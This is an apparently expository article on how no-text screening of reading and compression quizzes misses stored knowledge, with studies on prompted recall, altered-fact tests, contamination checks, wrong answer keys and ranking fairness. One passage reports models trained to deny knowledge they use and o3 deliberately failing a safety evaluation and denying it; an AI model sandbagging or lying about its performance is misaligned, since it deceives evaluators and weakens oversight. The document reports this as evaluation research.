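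| Completion | 1 | Continue the Wikipedia text, which stops just before the answer |
| Contextual | 1 | Answer a question placed at the end of the same text |
| Direct | 2 | Name the second thing from the first, with no text (where did Oasis first play?) |
| Reverse | 2 | Name the first thing from the second, with no text (who first played at the Boardwalk?) |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Answer the direct and reverse questions with options |

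The models answered each question eight times. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model, if more than half of the answers to the completion or contextual question were right. They counted it as known only if more than half of the answers to each of the four direct and reverse questions were right.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it.

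These figures overstate how often a single no-text question would miss a stored fact, because failing any one of the four questions counts as a failure. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, so a no-text test using only those questions would have missed about 17 percent. Some of the "encoded" facts may also have been good guesses from the Wikipedia text, although the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

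Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited fifth. But it recalled only 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. This complicates screening because the questions that remain after a no-text test tend to be about obscure details, which a model is most likely to have stored without being able to recall.

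Recall can also work better in one direction than the other. GPT-5 recalled 74 percent of its encoded facts on the reverse questions, about nine percentage points less than on the direct ones. When the questions came with answer options, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognize answers they couldn't produce. A model might therefore fail to say who first played at the Boardwalk, then answer correctly after reading a summary that mentions Oasis for another reason. To catch such cases, an evaluator can run the no-text test in both directions, even if the final quiz uses only one.

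In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts stored inside language models. They asked three open models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, with an average advantage of 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 to 57 percent for Gemma 2.

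For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer by hand. For 9 percent of all questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2 percent when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

Luck may explain some of these cases, because the right answer only had to rank above the distinct wrong answers that the model had produced. A question about who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, had just four wrong answers, so even a classifier that ranked answers at random would sometimes put the right one first. The models were also small. Still, the result suggests that repeating the no-text test, which helps with luck and unreliable recall, will never uncover everything a model has stored.

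### Too little reasoning, caution and deliberate failure

A model may also fail because the no-text test allowed it too little reasoning before it answered. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the reasoning-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. These were single facts that needed no working out, so the reasoning probably helped the models recall them.

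Turning reasoning on may not be enough to get a model to recall what it knows. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concludes that such models don't, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling knowledge. An evaluator can easily add that instruction to the no-text prompt.

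A model's reluctance to answer can hide even more of its knowledge. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) let models decline to answer questions, with and without retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without text but only 18.6 percent with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. If an evaluator had screened a quiz with Gemini 1.5 Pro under those conditions, every question would have passed the screen, whatever the model knew. These models are old, but a no-text test will understate the knowledge of any model that is more willing to answer when it has some text. Requiring an answer both with and without the text removes most of this effect.

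That rule won't help if a model gives wrong answers on purpose. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes models trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. It also cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied doing so. Neither case involved a reading quiz, where a model would usually have little to gain from failing.

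### How a summary can get credit for a remembered answer

Knowledge that a model fails to recall without the text does little harm when the model gets the full source, which contains the answer. It matters much more when the test measures what a summary or compressed text has left out. If a summary drops a fact but keeps enough of the surrounding material for the model to recall it, the model can answer from memory, and the evaluator will conclude that the summary preserved the fact.

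*Telegraph English* (2026), which describes a method for rewriting text in a compact symbolic form, uses a common scoring rule. A model answers multiple-choice questions from the original text and then from the compressed version, and a question counts as an error if the model gets it right only from the original. Deleting a fact therefore doesn't count as an error if the model remembers it.

Joren and colleagues found many right answers of this kind. They had a model judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer each question. When it didn't, the strongest models still answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the test. The researchers attribute most of these right answers to questions the models could also answer with no text, but some remained after they removed those questions.

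One question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that knew the series but not the film could take the name from the text and supply the role from memory. It would fail without the text, even though the text doesn't contain the answer. Not all the remaining cases show the text prompting the model's memory, because other right answers had different explanations, such as yes-or-no questions, lucky readings of an ambiguous question and mistakes by the judging model.

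The clearest evidence comes from Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*. They collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about a question, removed any statement that gave the answer, and then gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. The related facts improved its recall much more than meaningless text of similar length did.

In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra when given a list of facts about the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so some lists may still have mentioned the right name in another context, which would have made it easier to pick. A summary can also make the answer easier to pick by mentioning it.

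Replacing the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times also raised accuracy, from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation before it answers. A summary could therefore raise a score slightly even if it contained no relevant information.

*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with xRAG, a system that compresses a passage into a single list of numbers for a language model. On TriviaQA, the system's word-overlap score was 19.38 with no passage, 24.78 with a passage from a different question, and 29.88 with the right one. About half of the gain over no text therefore didn't depend on having the right passage. The wrong passage may mainly have changed how the model worded its answers, since it is unclear whether it made the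 outputs more likely to contain a correct answer. Either way, comparing the right passage only with no text would have attributed the whole gain to the passage's content.

### Testing with an omitted or altered fact

An evaluator can separate reading from prompted memory by changing one fact in the text and watching the answer. In the bridge-repair example, none of the three screening models could say how many cables the crew replaced. Suppose a summary of the report contains this sentence:

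- Original: "The crew replaced 48 of the bridge's cables before it reopened in October."
- Fact omitted: "The crew replaced some of the bridge's cables before it reopened in October."
- Fact altered: "The crew replaced 56 of the bridge's cables before it reopened in October."

If the model answers 48 after reading the second version, the number didn't come from the summary. If it answers 56 after reading the third version, it got the number from that text. If it answers 48 instead, it relied on memory.

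The omitted-fact version gives a better floor than the no-text test for judging a summary. Suppose 100 free-response questions have survived screening, and the evaluator runs them again in fresh contexts with these results:

| Text supplied | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 5 |
| Summary, with the answer to each question removed | 20 |
| Summary as written | 65 |
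| Full article | 95 |

The unrelated text doesn't raise the score, so length alone doesn't explain the 15 extra answers the model gives with a summary that omits the answer. With the no-text score as the floor, the summary recovers (65 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 67 percent. With the omitted-fact score as the floor, it recovers (65 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 60 percent.

The second figure matches the summary's contents if the summary states 60 of the 100 answers. The model would then get 57 of those 60 right by reading (95 percent) and 8 of the other 40 right from memory or inference (20 percent), for a total of 65. This assumes that the model finds answers in the summary as reliably as in the article, and that the summary's actual gaps are as easy to fill as the ones the evaluator made. The evaluator can check this by marking which answers the summary states and counting how many of the remaining questions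 the model gets right.

The altered-fact version shows what happens when memory and text disagree. Suppose the evaluator writes false answers into the summary for the 20 questions that the model could answer with the fact removed. The model gives the false answer to 14, the original answer to five, and no answer to one. On the five, memory overrides the text, so those questions are poor tests of reading. On the 14, the model follows the text when it contains an answer, but the omitted-fact result shows that the model can also answer when the text doesn't. An evaluator who ran only the altered-fact test would have judged those 14 questions safe.

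When a fact has been removed, the model can also reach the right answer by inference. If the summary says that the bridge had 120 cables and that 72 are original, the model can calculate that the other 48 are not. This counts as a success for the summary, since it still conveys the information. The evaluator should look for such clues in the text, or give the summary to a model that finished training before the report appeared. If that model also answers 48, the summary probably implies the answer.

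Removing words can lower the score simply by making the passage harder to understand. To control for this, Oh and colleagues also hide an equally long stretch of text that doesn't support the answer. If both deletions lower the score equally, the missing fact isn't the cause.

Models differ in how they handle an altered fact. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) reports that models typically abstained when the text contradicted what they knew, though Llama 2 more often gave the remembered answer. An altered passage may also help a model recall the original fact. In *DisentQA* (2022), which trains models to give one answer from the passage and another from memory, some models gave better answers from memory with an altered passage than with none. A remembered answer in this test therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it could have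 recalled it without the passage.

*When Less is More* (2026) applies the altered-fact test to compression. The researchers trained models of different sizes to compress passages into lists of numbers, from which another model reconstructed the text. Some passages contained false statements, such as that Einstein was born in France, and the answer choices included both the passage's answer and plausible real-world ones. In one case, the reconstructed text changed a white strawberry to a red one.

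Larger compressors often did worse. When passages were compressed to a sixteenth of their length, answers matched the passage 82 percent of the time with a three-billion-parameter Llama compressor and 65 percent of the time with a 90-billion-parameter one. But the larger one scored higher on BLEU, which measures how closely the reconstructed wording matches the original (0.86 compared with 0.81), so an evaluator who looked only at wording would have preferred it. The accuracy figures don't show how many wrong answers came from memory. The larger compressors also did worse on questions about who did what to whom, where prior knowledge should matter less, so some of the drop was probably ordinary distortion.

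### Contamination that other checks miss

An evaluator who doubts a low no-text score might look for signs that the model trained on the test, but those checks can miss such training too. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions and tested them on the English originals. The table shows the models' English accuracy after training with none of the Arabic questions and with all of them.

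| Model | No Arabic test questions | All Arabic test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Two standard checks on the English questions mostly missed this. One checks whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the wording of test items, and on MMLU it did worse than chance for every model. The other shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one, and tests whether the model can name its original position. It gave a clear signal for Llama, which was right up to 64 percent of the time compared with 25 percent for guessing, but no consistent signal for the other models.

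The models trained on more Arabic questions also had more training data overall, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passages, Llama's word-overlap score rose from 0.364 to 0.569 with all the Arabic material, but Mistral's fell from 0.302 to 0.114.

The no-text test does fairly well in this comparison. MMLU has no passages, so a no-text test can measure this kind of rise in accuracy, though it can't reveal the cause. If a model fails the no-text test, a clean result from an English contamination check does not prove that the model has never seen the material.

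*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. It measures the probability that the model assigns to a test item before and after the model is shown another item from the same test. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material but can lower the model's confidence on material it has memorized. The method almost perfectly separated datasets that models had trained on from datasets they hadn't. Because the check doesn't depend on answers, caution and failed recall can't hide exposure in the same way. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, can be affected by training on similar data, and gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't be used to identify which questions to remove.

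Averages can mislead in another way. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, studied methods that try to stop a contaminated model from using memorized answers. They trained Llama 2 on half of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and compared it with a clean version. Before correction, the two models' average scores differed by 32 percentage points. One method, LNE-blocking, cut the difference to 2.35 points, which looks like near-complete success.

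Hou and colleagues then asked each question 50 times and compared the models question by question. The corrected model still did too well on some questions and now did too badly on others, and the two errors canceled in the average. The mean difference per question fell from 38 points to 19. When they grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and gave each group equal weight, the difference fell only from 33 points to 29. So the method removed about half of the error by the first measure and a tenth by the second, far less than the average suggested.

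The same thing can happen in a no-text test. When students took the College English Test without the passages, their average score was near chance, even though there were some questions that most of them could answer.

### What a low no-text score still establishes

Screening is still worthwhile, even though it may miss some questions that the model can answer from prior knowledge. The no-text test takes little effort and catches the clearest cases, which can be numerous. It removed about half of the QuALITY questions and nine-tenths of the questions about well-known novels.

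A low no-text score also limits how much of a later score can come from unaided recall. In the example with the summary, the model got five of 100 questions right without the text, so unaided recall and guessing together account for only about five of the 65 right answers. This limit holds if the evaluator measured the no-text score on new attempts, with the same answering rules and at least as much reasoning as in the scored run. The no-text score does not measure prompted recall, which is why the omitted-fact score was 15 points higher.

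The size of the remaining problem depends on the source text. Calderon and colleagues drew their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data, so their figures are probably close to a worst case. If the text covers events after the training cutoff, a model that fails the no-text test does lack the knowledge, so the ordinary test is usually enough.

For older published texts, the evaluator can run the omitted-fact test on a sample of questions before deciding whether to apply it to the whole quiz. With 100 questions, chance typically moves a score of 20 percent by about four points, so a 15-point gap between the omitted-fact and no-text scores is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two scores are about equal, prompted recall probably adds little, and the no-text score can serve as the floor.

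## How screening changes the benchmark and the comparison between models

No-text screening removes questions that test well-known facts or easy inferences, so a larger share of the remaining questions test obscure details. It also tends to keep questions with errors, because a model that gives the right answer still fails if the answer key is wrong. If the screening models are also in the comparison, the remaining questions can favor some models over others.

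### What is left after screening

In the bridge-repair example, five of the six questions that the question rule kept ask for a name, a number or a date, and only one asks for a cause. A summary that listed the figures but left out the engineers' reasoning would score well on that quiz.

Obscure facts suit a test of web search such as *LiveBrowseComp*, but a person who shortens a report usually wants to keep its main points, which are often the easiest to know or guess without reading the report.

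*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) found a similar shift when people tried to write questions that a model would fail. The researchers collected 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, including children's stories, graduate-level exams and Wikipedia. For half of the questions, they paid writers extra for fooling a model called UnifiedQA. These writers more often wrote generic questions, such as which of four statements is correct, and questions about numbers. The source and length of the passage had no clear effect on how much harder the questions were for models than for people, so choosing harder articles may not make a quiz harder.

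Wrong answer keys can survive screening too. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the question writer confused two dates in the report and put 1934 in the key. A model that knows the right year answers 1931 without the report and is marked wrong, so the question appears to depend on the report. The full-text check should catch the error, unless the checking model confuses the same two dates.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for how screening changes the share of errors:

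θ = π*c* / *f*

Here π is the share of questions with a wrong key before screening, *c* is the share of those questions that screening keeps, *f* is the share of all questions that it keeps, and θ is the share of kept questions with a wrong key. Suppose 2 percent of questions still have a wrong key after the full-text check, and the no-text test keeps 90 percent of these. If it keeps half of all questions, 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 3.6 percent of the remaining questions have a wrong key. If it keeps only a tenth, as with SagaScale's questions about novels, the share is 18 percent.

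Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that people have since relabeled. About 11 percent of the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28 percent among the images that one image classifier got wrong, and to 61 percent among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11 percent of those 1,892 images were hard in the usual sense, with a correct label and a single labeled object.

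The effect should be weaker in a no-text test. Guo's classifiers had the images, so when they all failed on one, a wrong label was often the best explanation. Models without the article fail many sound questions because they lack the information, so sound questions survive the screening too. If half of the questions survive, the share with wrong keys can at most double, even if all the questions with wrong keys survive.

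Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders chose expert questions because models failed them, also contained many errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a review that confirmed 668 questions as correct and revised another 1,143. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The review doesn't show that choosing questions this way caused the errors, since very hard questions are also difficult to write correctly.

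### Comparing the removed and kept questions

To see how screening has changed a quiz, the evaluator can draw 100 removed and 100 kept questions at random, mix them together, and give them to people who don't know which are which. The readers answer each question from the source text without seeing the key, then record its topic and type. These made-up results show what the evaluator might find in a quiz that lost half of its questions:

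| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a reason | 40 | 20 |
| Asks for a number or date | 15 | 40 |
| Asks for a name | 30 | 30 |
| Asks for something else | 15 | 10 |
| Reader's answer matches the key | 96 | 88 |

Questions about reasons have fallen from 30 percent of the original quiz to 20 percent of the screened one. The evaluator can write more of them, or weight each question type by its original share. If a model scores 60 percent on reasons and 90 percent on everything else, it scores 84 percent on the screened quiz and 81 percent after weighting. Weighting can't help if screening has removed nearly every question of one type.

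The eight-point difference in agreement is also worth investigating, because chance typically produces a difference of about four points with samples of 100. A person should reread the 12 kept questions on which the reader and the key disagreed, and the evaluator may need to check the rest of the quiz too.

A check that takes less work is to look for questions that weak models get right and strong models get wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this pattern as a common sign of a plausible but incorrect answer key. Beam's developers also showed a model each question with its answer and dropped the question if the model judged the answer invalid. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among 25 questions from a high school exam. Other questions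 it reviewed were just difficult or depended on images, so the evaluator should review such questions before deleting any.

Human review can apparently keep errors from building up. Guo examined AdVQA, a set of image questions that people wrote to fool models. Annotators disagreed about the official answer to 10.5 percent of its questions, compared with 19.2 percent in VQA v2, an ordinary set. Guo had expected more disagreement in AdVQA, and suggests there was less because its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

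### Two equally good readers

Suppose models A and B read equally well but were trained on different articles. A free-response quiz has 100 questions about A's articles and 100 about B's. Each model can answer 60 of the questions about its own articles from memory and none of the others. With the text, each model answers those 60 correctly, along with 80 percent of the other 140.

Both models score 86 percent on the full quiz. If the evaluator screens with A alone, the screen removes the 60 questions that A can answer from memory but keeps the 60 that B can. On the remaining 140 questions, A gets 112 right, or 80 percent. B gets 124 right, or 89 percent, and appears to be the better reader.

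Older tests that screened for difficulty had the same kind of unfairness, although the models could see all of the material. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. They used AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats this until there are few left to remove.

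Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80 to 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. When the filter and the tested model shared a base model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

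Some of the changes in rank were probably due to chance, because the scores on the hardest versions were so close. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. They suggest filtering with several different models, which might reduce the unfairness but wouldn't remove the bias toward disputed examples.

A test can become much harder for the model used to build it than for other models. In Sugawara and colleagues' results, UnifiedQA scored 72 percent on the ordinary questions and 27 percent on those written to fool it, a drop of 45 points. The average score of eight other models fell by 14 points, from 82 to 67 percent (the drop is calculated from unrounded scores), and people's accuracy fell by three points.

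Ovcharov found a related pattern in the judges' examination that Claude Haiku 4.5 screened without seeing the questions. Models that had chosen the same option as Haiku more often showed a larger drop in accuracy from the removed items to the kept ones. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models, but only 0.58 without one model that answered A to almost everything.

Ovcharov also gave the models samples of 200 removed and 400 kept items with the questions visible. Haiku scored 80.5 percent on the removed items and 57.5 percent on the kept ones, while Amazon's Nova Pro scored 73.9 and 58.0, so Haiku's lead of nearly seven points on the removed items disappeared on the kept ones. However, Llama 3.3 70B, which took no part in the screening, had an even larger drop than Haiku, from 79.0 to 54.0 percent, so these results don't show that the screening hurt Haiku in particular.

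An evaluator can look for such a penalty by comparing a screening model with other models from the same family. For *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped filter the questions, with other Claude models. They also compared model families used in the filtering with families that weren't, although the second group contained only three models.

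Even a filter that doesn't involve the tested models can shift the comparison. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports that, on a selected subset of HellaSwag, Llama models scored an average of 1.48 points lower than on the whole test, and Gemma models 0.51 points lower. The 0.97-point difference between these drops is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

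### Four ways to make the comparison fairer

The table shows several screening rules applied to models A and B. The outside panel is made up of models that are not in the ranking. Its prior knowledge happens to cover half of the questions that A can answer from prior knowledge and half of those that B can.

| Rule | Questions scored | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 200 | 86% | 86% |
| Screen with A alone | 140 | 80% | 89% |
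| Remove what either model knows | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Screen separately for each model | 140 each, 80 shared | 80% | 80% |
| Screen with an outside panel | 140 | 84% | 84% |

Removing every question that any compared model can answer without the text treats the models equally, but the quiz shrinks with each model added. For each of six models, Wang (2025), in *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack*, kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the supporting documents and incorrectly without them. This left between 594 and 886 of the 1,582 questions for each model, but only 129 were common to all six. A score of 80 percent typically varies by chance by about 3.5 points on 129 questions, compared with one point on 1,582.

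Wang therefore used a separate set for each model. This keeps more questions, but the models no longer take the same test. Suppose models A and B read equally well, but the articles A knows are easier to read than the articles B knows. Both models correctly answer 90 percent of the unremembered questions about the easier articles and 70 percent of those about the harder ones. Separate screening leaves A with mostly hard questions and B with mostly easy ones, so A scores 76 percent and B scores 84.

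Separate sets are better for studying changes within one model. Wang studied how accuracy changes as irrelevant text makes the input longer. Accuracy hardly fell before the filtering, but fell clearly for every model afterward. It also fell on the 129 shared questions, so the differences between the sets can't explain the whole result.

An outside panel gives every model the same questions, and the set doesn't change when a new model is added. But the panel's prior knowledge may overlap more with A's than with B's. If it matched A's exactly, B would get the same unfair advantage as when A screened the quiz alone. A weak panel also leaves many questions that stronger models can answer. After Haiku's screening, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each still got about half of the items right with the questions hidden. Ovcharov recommends screening with models from several companies and accepting a smaller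 quiz.

Models used for screening are sometimes ranked on the final test too. In Arya's RECON test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were two of the three screeners and also took the final test. GPT-5.1 still had the highest score among the systems that worked from the case files. The two-of-three rule limited any penalty, because a question stayed in the test if GPT-5.1 was the only screener that could answer it.

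The evaluator can also publish results on both the full and the screened sets. The full set keeps the original number and mix of questions, while the screened set limits the effect of prior knowledge. If the same model leads on both, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the screening. If the order reverses, the evaluator can look at the removed questions to find out why. Publishing both results takes no extra model runs if the evaluator has saved every answer, but readers may still quote whichever score suits them.

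For a single comparison, it is usually best to remove every question that any of the models can answer without the text, and to publish the full-set results as well. If too few questions remain, the evaluator can instead screen with an outside panel and report each model's no-text score on the remaining questions, or keep every question and use the recovered share.

### When newer models arrive

A screened quiz goes out of date as new models learn more. Suppose screening by a panel leaves 1,000 questions in 2026, and model C scores 78 percent on them with the text. In 2027, a new model, D, can answer 150 of them without the text. The evaluator removes those, and D scores 77 percent on the other 850.

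D scores two points higher than C on the 850 questions that remain after screening. C's score seems slightly higher than D's because it comes from a different quiz, which included the 150 removed questions. C answered 142 of those correctly, but only 75 percent of the remaining 850.

Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that constantly updating a benchmark makes progress hard to track because there is no stable baseline. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The ranking's second version used harder questions, so the same score meant different things in the two versions. The paper recommends anchor items, which are questions kept the same across versions to put scores on a common scale.

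For a reading or compression quiz, an evaluator can combine anchor items with regular updates:

1. Set aside a common core of, say, 200 questions that have passed screening and human review. Keep them private and give them to every model.
2. Publish the rest of the quiz in dated versions, each with its source texts, question list, answer key, screening details and grader version.
3. Never change a version after publishing it. Put corrections and newly screened questions in the next one.
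4. Run the no-text test on the core and the current version for every new model, before looking at its score with the text.
5. Give each new version to several older models as well as the new ones, and save all the answers.

The core will gradually lose questions too. If D can answer 12 of the 200 without the text, the evaluator can report D's score on all 200, then compare every model on the other 188, using saved answers to recalculate the older scores. If each generation of models could answer 6 percent of the remaining questions without the text, about 147 would be left after five generations. A new core should start before the old one becomes too small, and some models should be tested on both. Private or invented texts suit the core, while recent texts, or unseen ones released in stages, suit the dated versions.

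The older models in step 5 show how much harder a new version is. Suppose three of them scored 80, 74 and 62 percent on the old version and score 75, 69 and 57 on the new one. Each dropped five points, so a new model's 78 percent roughly equals 83 on the old version. If the drops had been one, five and nine points, a single correction would not work for all scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a more precise method, which estimates each question's difficulty and uses results from the same models to put different question sets on one scale.

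Changing the question writer is another reason to retest older models. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of tests written by models, found that rankings depended on which model wrote the questions for some kinds of test but not others. Models usually had only a modest advantage or disadvantage on questions written by their own family.

On a multiple-choice quiz, a new model's no-text score also needs to be corrected for any preference for one letter, which can be mistaken for knowledge. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92 percent of the time on Ovcharov's screened items. A was correct more often than the other letters, so this preference alone would have given the model a score of 28.7 percent, close to its actual 29.2 percent.

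Repeating the screening may produce a different quiz. When Ovcharov reran Haiku through Anthropic's own service instead of Amazon's, about 5 percent of its answers changed, although its total score stayed nearly the same. A published list of the remaining questions is therefore more useful than instructions for repeating the screening.

The grader can change as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that moving to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. Regrading the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Quiz answers with a clear key should be less sensitive to a grader change than essays, but the evaluator can regrade a fixed sample whenever the grader changes. One model version in that study became unavailable before the work was finished, so the evaluator should run this comparison while the old grader is still available.
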